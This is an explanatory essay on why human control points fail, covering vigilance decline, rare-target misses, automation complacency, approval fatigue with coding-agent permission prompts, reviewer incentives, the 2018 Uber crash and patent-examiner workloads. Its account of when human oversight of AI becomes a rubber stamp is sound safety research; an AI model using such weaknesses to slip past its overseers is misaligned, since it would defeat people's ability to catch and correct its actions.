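# Inattentive and overloaded reviewers: why human control points fail, and what staffing and design can do

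## What is a human control point, and how can a well-placed one fail?

A human control point is a step in a process at which a person can stop, change or approve something before it takes effect. Whoever does the checking is the reviewer, whatever their job title. An airport security officer who studies the X-ray image of a bag before it goes on to the gate is a reviewer. So is a radiologist who checks a head scan, and the bleeding that an AI tool has marked on it, before the report goes to the emergency doctors. Many programmers now work with coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves, and they act as reviewers when an agent prompts them for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this arrangement in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and reports that after many clicks on "approve", people stop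 paying close attention to what they are approving, a side effect the company calls approval fatigue.

Organisations set up control points where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and some laws now require them for AI systems. People writing about AI usually call them "human oversight" or "human in the loop".

Whether a control point works depends on its place in the process and on whether the person there can do the job. Some checks come too late in the process. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes offices that review a sample of automated decisions after they have taken effect. This may find errors, but the harm may already have happened. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents. If an agent asks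 only after it has done something irreversible, it has notified the person without giving them any control.

Anyone can find a misplaced check by drawing the process on paper, but the drawing won't show whether the reviewer will check reliably. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and its reason is particular to AI agents. An agent's user is both worker and overseer, so the person who wants the task finished also has to judge, at each step, whether the agent should be allowed to continue.

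### Five things that have to happen

Suppose a company pays its suppliers once a day. A clerk looks at each invoice and can put it on hold, and at four o'clock the bank sends every payment not on hold. One morning a fraudster posing as a regular supplier sends an invoice with a new bank account number. For the clerk's check to stop that payment, five things have to happen, and each can go wrong.

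1. The item has to reach the reviewer, together with the evidence that something is wrong. The clerk's screen may show the supplier's name and the amount but leave out the account number.
2. The reviewer has to notice the evidence. The account number may be on the screen, but this is the 180th invoice of the day and the clerk's eyes slide past it.
3. The reviewer has to understand it. The clerk may see the new number and take it for an ordinary change of bank.
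4. The reviewer needs the authority and the will to stop the item. The clerk may suspect fraud, but the manager has told staff never to hold a regular supplier's invoice, or the last late payment earned the clerk a reprimand.
5. The stop has to come in time. The clerk may reach the invoice at ten past four.

The flowchart is the same in all five versions, and it correctly shows the clerk between the invoice and the bank. But the versions need quite different remedies. For example, adding a second clerk wouldn't help if the screen hides the account number, and improving the screen wouldn't solve the problem with the manager.

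*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from fields including psychology, computer science and law, sets out nearly the same sequence. In this framework, overseers need to have the right information, detect the relevant cues, interpret them correctly and be able to act. Intervention must also be feasible in the situation, which depends on timing, the effort and cost of stepping in, and the risk that the intervention itself does damage.

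Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead. They say an effective overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The need for causal power rules out what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. Drink or lack of sleep can undermine self-control, but so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, and they count oversight under those conditions as ineffective. Psychologists have studied that kind of wandering for decades in experiments on vigilance. Separating power from intention helps with the fourth step above, because the records look the same whether a clerk lacks permission to hold an invoice or is afraid to hold it, and new permissions would fix only the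 first problem.

Experimental evidence indicates that checks break down at different steps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, a fault that the supplied automatic tests did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that those tests covered only basic functions. One such program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero.

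The researchers traced 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. In 65 of them, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test. In 40, the checking addressed a risk that came from the task's requirements, and in 35 it produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and repaired it in 26. Two more repairs came about in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Most failures therefore occurred before the participant had evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five cases the evidence was on the screen and the participant did not see what it meant. Lack of authority did not cause any of the failures, since every participant was free to edit the code.

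Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. Of the 43 failed attempts with a confidence rating, 34 were rated 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The percentages should not be applied to real software work, because the tasks were small, one participant said they felt low-stakes, and the share of defects resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

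A willing reviewer can also fail because of how the employer sets up the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through every answer in turn, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

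### Catch rate, false alarms and prevalence

Measuring a reviewer takes at least two numbers. The catch rate is the share of truly bad items that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags or stops. These are the hit rate and false-alarm rate of signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how people pick signals out of noise. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines them by the same two fractions. The usefulness of the reviewer's stops also depends on prevalence, the share of items reaching the reviewer that are truly bad.

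Take 10,000 items of which 10 are bad, a prevalence of 0.1%. The reviewer catches 70% of the bad items and wrongly stops 1% of the good ones. Seven bad items are then caught and three get through. One per cent of 9,990 good items is about 100, so the reviewer makes about 107 stops in all, and only 7 of them, roughly 6.5%, are right. In general, with catch rate H, false-alarm rate F and prevalence p, the share of stops that are right is

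Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p)).

If 1,000 of the 10,000 items were bad, a reviewer with the same skill would make 700 correct stops and 90 false alarms, so 89% of stops would be right. Someone who hears that fifteen out of sixteen stops were needless may conclude that the reviewer is careless or timid, when the cause is mostly that bad items are rare.

A check can be worthwhile even when few of its stops are correct. The reviewer in the example stops about 14 harmless items for each bad one caught. That is worthwhile if missing a bad item does far more harm than 14 needless delays, as it might with a command that deletes a customer database, but not if the worst outcome is a small overpayment.

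A reviewer can always catch more bad items by being more suspicious, so the catch rate alone means little. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that tests of how well people check AI-assisted work reward suspicion if they score only hits. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell bad from good, written d′, from the readiness to say "bad". It calculates d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where H is the catch rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. The reviewer above has a d′ of about 2.85. With the same d′, catching 90% of bad items would mean accepting a false-alarm rate of about 5.8%, which would stop about 580 harmless items.

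| Reviewer of 10,000 items, 10 of them bad | Bad items caught | Harmless items stopped | Approval rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly stops 1% | 7 | 100 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Equally able, more suspicious | 9 | 582 | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Stops 107 items at random | 0.1 on average | 107 | 98.9% | 98.8% |

The reviewer who approves everything has the highest accuracy in the table, because 9,990 of the 10,000 approvals are correct. The approval rate is also a poor sign of attention, because it is the same for the reviewer who catches seven bad items and the one who stops items at random.

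A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are inattentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company took this as a hint that many people approve by reflex, but granted that most of the commands were probably safe. If at most 3% of the commands were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would also have approved at least 97%. Anthropic had to run a separate experiment with commands it knew to be dangerous to learn how many users catch. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. EDPS treats that figure as a reason to ask whether officers exercise their own judgement, but the figure alone does not show whether they do.

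Catch rates are harder to measure, because in ordinary work nobody keeps a list of the bad items that got through. Even with such a list, a small sample leaves wide uncertainty. Catching seven of ten bad items is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

### When the reviewer is checking a machine

Reviewers increasingly receive the outputs of automated systems that are usually right, and this changes how they check. Automation complacency is checking a machine less because it is usually right. Automation bias is following a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. If the company in the example bought software that screens invoices for fraud, a complacent clerk would stop opening the invoices that the software had passed. A clerk with automation bias would open the invoice, see the changed account number, and still release the payment because the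 software had marked it "verified". Complacency mostly affects the step of noticing, and bias the step of understanding.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects experts and novices, whether they work alone or in teams. It leads people to miss problems the machine didn't flag and to act on wrong advice. For example, in a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were incorrect, whatever their level of experience.

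Both habits are understandable. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system performs well, it is rational to turn one's attention to other work. But after months without a bad outcome, the reviewer comes to believe that not looking is safe. Sources differ on what training can do about this. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, whereas EDPS cites research in which trainees who experienced real system failures showed less of it. The two are compatible if training weakens the bias without removing it, and an organisation that relies on a briefing alone should expect some of it to remain.

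### What designers wrongly assume about overseers

EDPS lists twelve assumptions that people make when they put a human in charge of an automated decision system, and cites a real case against each. In the table below, the first two assumptions are about the technology, the next seven are about how people and machines interact, and the last three are about human behaviour.

| Mistaken assumption | Case |
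|---|---|
| The system will run only in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky (2016) |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of serious illness |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately after wrong AI suggestions |
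| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Advisers to the English exams regulator Ofqual could not change its grading algorithm (2020) |
| Human and machine together work better | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control system |
| Operators have adequate means to override | Polish job-centre advisers had the right to change a classification but little chance to use it |
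| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a weak system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training to interpret a violence-risk score |
| Operators are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television on a phone before a fatal crash (2018) |
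| Operators have intentions that fit the role | Australian welfare staff worked to targets that put the volume of debt notices first |

The Polish and Australian cases are the most relevant to well-placed checks, because in both an employee had formal power over the decision at the right step. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. EDPS classifies the case as a lack of means to override, though a manager's ban is at least as much a problem of authority.

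In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), a computer compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. Investigations found that many staff processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that favoured volume over accuracy. More staff working to the same targets would presumably have sent more notices.

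Other entries fit less well. The Tesla and Babylon cases mainly show why a machine needs a check, and are less useful for explaining why a check fails. Ofqual's advisers were an outside group, and nobody had asked them to approve individual grades. EDPS picked all twelve examples to make a point, so they cannot show how often such arrangements fail. Sterz and colleagues note studies in which human operators caught automated systems' errors.

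In the Uber crash, the case where the reviewer is easiest to blame, American accident investigators found that the driver's distraction had prevented timely action, but also that Uber's design had not done enough to make sure the driver was watching. EDPS recommends this kind of inquiry after any failure of oversight. If a controller misses a critical alert, EDPS advises investigators to ask why the system allowed so many alerts to pile up and why the procedures gave so little help, instead of why the controller did not intervene.

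## Why do reviewers stop noticing when almost nothing goes wrong?

The clerk in the invoice example had the changed account number on the screen and didn't see it. Misses like this become more common when bad items are rare. Psychologists have studied the problem since the Second World War, first in people watching radar screens and later in people searching luggage and supervising machines. More recently, economists have asked what it would cost to keep someone checking a machine that hardly ever errs.

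### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrew on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that meant a German submarine. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, the aim was to find the best length for a radar operator's shift.

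Mackworth built a simple stand-in for the radar screen. A pointer moved round a blank white face, one step a second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. A single skip was easy to see, but people who watched for two hours caught about 85% of the skips at first and only about 75% after half an hour. Their detection rate then fell more slowly. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written for the US Army's tank crews, reports that the decrement appears in a wide range of tasks and that at least half of the loss usually comes within the first 15 minutes.

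Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. People who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour did as well afterwards as they had at the start. Another group expected a telephone message. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came after an hour and they were urged to try harder. Mackworth told a third group to be especially alert while a second display showed an aircraft that would enter a danger zone, but this had no effect.

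A call in the middle of the watch helped, but a warning given beforehand did not. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, attributes the call's benefit to interrupting the task and groups it with rest breaks and feedback on performance. An employer who responds to a missed item with a memo about staying alert is using the one remedy that failed. These experiments give more support to limits on screen time, such as the 20-minute limit for airport X-ray screeners in Europe.

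### Exhaustion or boredom?

One explanation of the decrement is that watching is hard work. The observer has to examine every event and decide whether it is a problem, which uses up mental resources faster than they recover. A rival explanation is that the task is too dull to hold attention, so the observer starts thinking about something else despite still being able to do it well. The first theory suggests reducing a reviewer's workload, while the second suggests increasing it.

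The best evidence for exhaustion comes from experiments on pace. When events arrive faster, people detect fewer signals, and their performance usually declines more steeply. Rarity alone can't explain this, because performance still suffers when researchers hold the proportion of signals constant. Irregular timing also makes performance worse, apparently because people can no longer rest between events. In a 1963 experiment that the National Academies describe, the performance of people watching three displays at once began to decline from the first signal.

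Other experiments fit the boredom explanation better. Adams and colleagues gave people complicated displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal might appear, and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout. If watching drained a fixed supply of attention, these people should have run out sooner. Exhaustion also doesn't easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, because one short message was hardly a rest. But Loeb and colleagues found that making a task more demanding helped only up to a rather low level of extra demand, beyond which the decline returned.

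Neither theory accounts for all of this, and the National Academies call the findings on complexity perplexing. In practice, both kinds of job are risky. Reviewers who have to judge a new item every two seconds probably need items to arrive more slowly, while those who spend hours watching a screen where little happens probably need something else to do.

Researchers also disagree about what changes in the observer. In 1963, Mackworth and Taylor found that people became worse at telling signals from background (a lower d′ in signal detection terms), while Broadbent and Gregory found that they demanded more evidence before reporting a signal. *The vigilance decrement* adds a third possibility, that the observer has stopped looking. A daydreaming observer reports nothing, whether or not a signal is present, and this is statistically hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two changes.

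The National Academies conclude that in most tasks people demand more evidence over time before they report a signal, perhaps because they learn how rare signals are. If so, part of the decline in detection is a response to that rarity.

### Rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of baggage screening. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. This rise in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

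One cause is a shifted threshold. Suppose that an observer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and that the prevalence is p. The observer should then call an item bad only if the evidence is at least

(1 − p) / p

times as likely to come from a bad item as from a good one. At 50% prevalence this ratio is 1, and at 1% it is 99. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, following the rule means missing 16% of bad items when half are bad, and 90% when one in a hundred is. The rule minimises the number of mistakes, but it treats a missed bomb and a needless bag search as equally serious. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the ratio at 1% prevalence should go back down to 1. People who screen bags or approve payments therefore have good reason to resist a shift that would be sensible in a task where all mistakes cost the same.

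The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to counteract. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to keep a lower threshold for reporting a target, and most failed. A series of short practice periods with many targets and full feedback succeeded, which is one argument for slipping known bad items into a reviewer's normal work.

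People also give up the search sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert separated this effect from the shift in threshold in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (2010). They raised and lowered the prevalence of weapons in simulated baggage over 1,000 trials. As weapons became rarer, people declared bags clear more quickly, but the time they took to find a weapon hardly changed, and neither did d′. The researchers concluded that rarity affects two decisions: whether a suspicious shape counts as a weapon, and when to stop looking. A manager can see only the earlier stopping in the records, as shorter times per item.

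Other psychologists objected that many of the misses might be slips of the finger, since a person who has pressed "no" hundreds of times in a row may press it again just before noticing the target. When experimenters let people correct their last answer, they caught their mistakes. *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) tested the same correction in a more realistic baggage search and found that people still often missed some types of rare targets. An "undo" button is worth having, but it helps only reviewers who have seen the problem.

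The laboratory studies tested prevalence rates down to about 1%. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) studied much rarer items, using records from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage. Of the 78 kinds of illegal item players had to find, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

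Game players have nothing at stake, so the exact rates don't carry over to airports. But comparing items within the same game still suggests that people adjust to how rare each kind of item is, as well as to how often items appear overall. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, gives the example of routine mammograms, where cancer is present in roughly 0.5–1% of examinations but any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. Similarly, a reviewer who often stops invoices for wrong totals may still be badly out of practice at spotting a changed bank account.

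### Machines that are nearly always right

A reviewer who checks a machine encounters few errors and also has reason to think that something else is already looking for them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They had to step in when it missed one.

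The machine caught a constant share of the faults for some participants, either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between these two levels every ten minutes for the others. People with a constant machine noticed only about a third of the faults it missed, while people with the changeable one noticed about four-fifths. The changeable machine's average reliability was midway between the two constant levels, so its advantage came from being unpredictable. In a second experiment, people whose only job was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the faults.

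These results help explain why practice does not cure complacency. The participants could see the faults, but they shifted their attention to where it seemed more useful. Nobody would want to make a machine erratic just to keep its supervisor alert, though, and few workplaces can free a reviewer from all other tasks.

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether better AI makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants who were good at mathematics. He had real test scores for every applicant, so he could mark each decision right or wrong. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI help or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, right about 85% of the time, or almost perfect. The recruiters knew which they had, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

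| Help received | Time per application | Followed the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | – | 72% |
| AI right 75% of the time | about 30 seconds | 53% | about 75% |
| AI right 85% of the time | about 19 seconds | 74% | about 74% |

The recruiters with the better AI spent less time than those with the worse one, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The result could equally mean that the worse AI made people work harder. The groups did not differ clearly on Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application.

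The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.5). A gap stands out only on a second measure, which also accounts for how confident recruiters were, and its statistical significance is borderline. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions used different words as well as different numbers to describe the two AIs, so it is unclear what people were reacting to. Collins expects the finding on time to hold up better than the one on accuracy.

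Collins also makes the more basic objection that the recruiters would have done better by accepting all of the better AI's recommendations. It would have scored 85% on its own, and they brought that down to 74%. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, similarly found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. Reviewers who make little effort therefore don't always defer to the AI, since they can glance at an item, feel sure, and overrule a correct prediction.

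### What does careful checking pay?

The recruiters' behaviour makes sense as a simple calculation. Suppose that a right decision is worth R to the reviewer, that checking an item properly costs k in time and effort, and that the machine is wrong with probability p. If a proper check always finds the error, it is worth doing only when

pR > k.

As p falls, the left side shrinks and the right side stays the same. Dell'Acqua builds a formal model on this idea and shows that decisions can get worse as the machine gets better. People always check a useless machine and don't need to check a perfect one, but in between they skip checks that would have caught errors. In the model, people who underestimate the machine check more and make better decisions as a result. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise treats workers' beliefs about an AI's ability as one factor that determines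 whether a better AI improves the combined result.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, studied what an employer would have to pay to keep people checking an AI's work. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that the pay needed rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer may then rationally delay using the better AI, use it unchecked and accept occasional failures, or stay with a worse one because it keeps people engaged.

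Suppose a proper check takes effort that the reviewer values at 20 cents, and the employer pays a bonus for each item that turns out right. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, the bonus must be at least $2 an item to make checking worthwhile. The minimum rises to $20 if the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, and to $200 if it is wrong one time in a thousand. The employer would pay this bonus on almost every item, since nearly all of them turn out right.

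Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this problem is general. When pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Other schemes, such as a large prize for a nearly perfect record, can slow this growth but cannot stop it as long as pay depends only on accuracy. The proof also covers random spot checks, because a randomly chosen item is no more likely than any other to contain an error. They propose planting errors on purpose, so that a reviewer's chance of meeting one no longer depends on how good the AI is.

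The proof assumes that the employer can't take money away from reviewers. A $200 fine for each missed error would give the same incentive and cost the employer little, but few people would accept a job on those terms. The threat of dismissal works like a fine, but a reviewer can lose no more than the job is worth. The model also leaves out conscience and professional pride, which surely keep many reviewers checking carefully. It is best read as a description of how much reviewing must depend on those motives when pay gives no incentive to be careful.

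Experiments support part of this account. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much of people's over-reliance on AI to poor incentives, and found that people and AI performed better together when the incentives changed during the task. The changing incentives also increased people's mental load, and they completed fewer tasks. An employer who pays reviewers to check more carefully should therefore expect them to work more slowly.

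### The Tempe crash

The Uber crash that EDPS lists happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. A test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat at the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the journey from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records with unusual precision where the operator was looking.

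The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes. While it was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. It streamed a television show for the whole trip. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

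The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The car did not alert the operator until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

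Earlier in the same trip, the operator had taken control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was switching itself off, so she could respond to a signal. But the design relied on her to notice danger without one, on a route she had already completed 73 times in self-driving mode.

Until the autumn before, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave the operator a tablet that made recording easier and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). In the NTSB's view, the change gave the remaining operator more to do and took away someone who could have spotted the danger or reminded her to watch the road. The 1993 simulator experiment is consistent with this view, since people caught nearly everything when watching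 was their only task.

Uber could also have found out that operators were not watching. Every car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber's Tempe centre employed 254 operators, so after finding 18 cases in a few checks, supervisors should have suspected that there were more. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's recordings. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

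The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. "Complacency" may understate the operator's conduct, since she was streaming a television show at work. The contracting model fits her case better than Mackworth's experiment, where attention faded after half an hour, because she set up her phone before the drive began. Looking away had caused her no trouble on dozens of earlier laps, and neither the car nor her employer had penalized it.

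Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

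### Do trained professionals do better?

Most of the laboratory participants were volunteers doing an unfamiliar task for an hour or two, with nothing at stake. Professionals have more skill and stronger motives, but they encounter far fewer bad items than Mackworth's volunteers, who had a skip to find every couple of minutes.

The low-prevalence effect carries over to experts. In *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The images were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, but radiologists may also read differently when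 they know they are in a study.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review showed that complacency also carries over to other settings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites examples from air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

The evidence for a decline over time is more mixed. The wartime radar observers got worse at detection even though they were trained and motivated. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), followed 360 experts reading the mammograms of more than a million women. As the experts worked through a batch, they became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they caught did not change significantly. Practice may be part of the reason. The National Academies describe an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people who had practised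 a detection task until it was automatic did not decline, while those doing a task that still needed deliberate effort got worse.

The kind of work probably also matters. An expert reading mammograms must record a decision on every case and can pause between cases. A safety driver has nothing to record while the car is driving correctly, cannot pause while it is moving, and may look away for 26 seconds without anyone finding out.

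## What happens when there is more to review than people can read?

The experts reading mammograms could pause between cases because the next case would wait. Many other reviewers get more work each day than they can do carefully, so they have to decide what to give up.

Suppose a careful check of an invoice takes three minutes, and the clerk from the earlier example has seven hours a day for checking. That is enough for 140 invoices, but 180 arrive. Utilisation, the share of a reviewer's time that incoming work would fill at a careful pace, is then 129%. If the clerk catches 70% of fraudulent invoices when working carefully, the choices look like this:

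| What the clerk does | Invoices left at the end of the day | Fraudulent invoices caught |
|---|---|---|
| Checks 140 and leaves 40 for tomorrow | 40 | 70% of those checked |
| Spends 2 minutes 20 seconds on each | 0 | Probably below 70% |
| Checks 140 and approves 40 unopened | 0 | 54% |
| Approves everything by default | 0 | 0% |

Only the first choice is easy for a manager to notice, because the backlog grows by 800 invoices in a month of 20 working days and suppliers start to phone. With the other three, the manager sees a clerk who finishes on time. Computer logs might show how long each invoice was open, but a short time can also mean an easy invoice or an experienced clerk. Missed frauds are discovered weeks later, if at all, and by then nobody can tell whether the clerk read those invoices.

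Some organisations rule out the first choice without noticing. For example, any invoice the clerk hasn't reached by the bank's four o'clock payment run counts as approved.

### Patent examiners with half the time

The best evidence that time pressure changes decisions comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners there spend an average of 19 hours per application searching earlier patents and publications, deciding whether the invention is new and not obvious, and writing up their reasons. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't state a ground for refusal must grant the patent. Time pressure should therefore lead examiners to grant too many patents, rather than to make mistakes in both directions.

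The US Patent Office gives examiners roughly 10–15% less time per application with each promotion to a higher pay grade. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used this rule to study about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared the same examiners at different grades, so the results don't simply reflect lenient examiners getting promoted.

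| Pay grade | Hours per application in artificial intelligence | Grant rate in all fields, compared with GS-7 |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 points |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.8 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 points |

The Office granted 68% of all applications in the period, so a rise of 18.6 percentage points is large. The estimate falls to 10.3 points when the researchers also account for years of experience, and they report the effect as 10 to 19 points.

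The kinds of rejection that became rarer also suggest that examiners were short of time. Rejecting an invention as obvious usually takes longer than rejecting it on other grounds, because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. With each promotion, these rejections fell as a share of all rejections, and examiners contributed a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Among inventions whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, an average of 44% succeeded at both foreign offices, but those that an examiner approved at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to do so than those approved at GS-7.

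The main objection is that promotion also loosens supervision. Examiners gain the right to sign some decisions alone at the upper level of GS-13, and all decisions at GS-14, so they might grant more patents because nobody is checking their work. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, where supervision didn't formally change. Rates also jumped at a promotion and then usually drifted down while the examiner stayed at the same grade, which fits examiners learning to work within a tighter time allowance. For supervision to explain this pattern, supervisors would have had to relax at each promotion and then slowly become stricter again. Frakes and Wasserman accept, however, that their data can't rule out supervisors informally trusting examiners more after each promotion.

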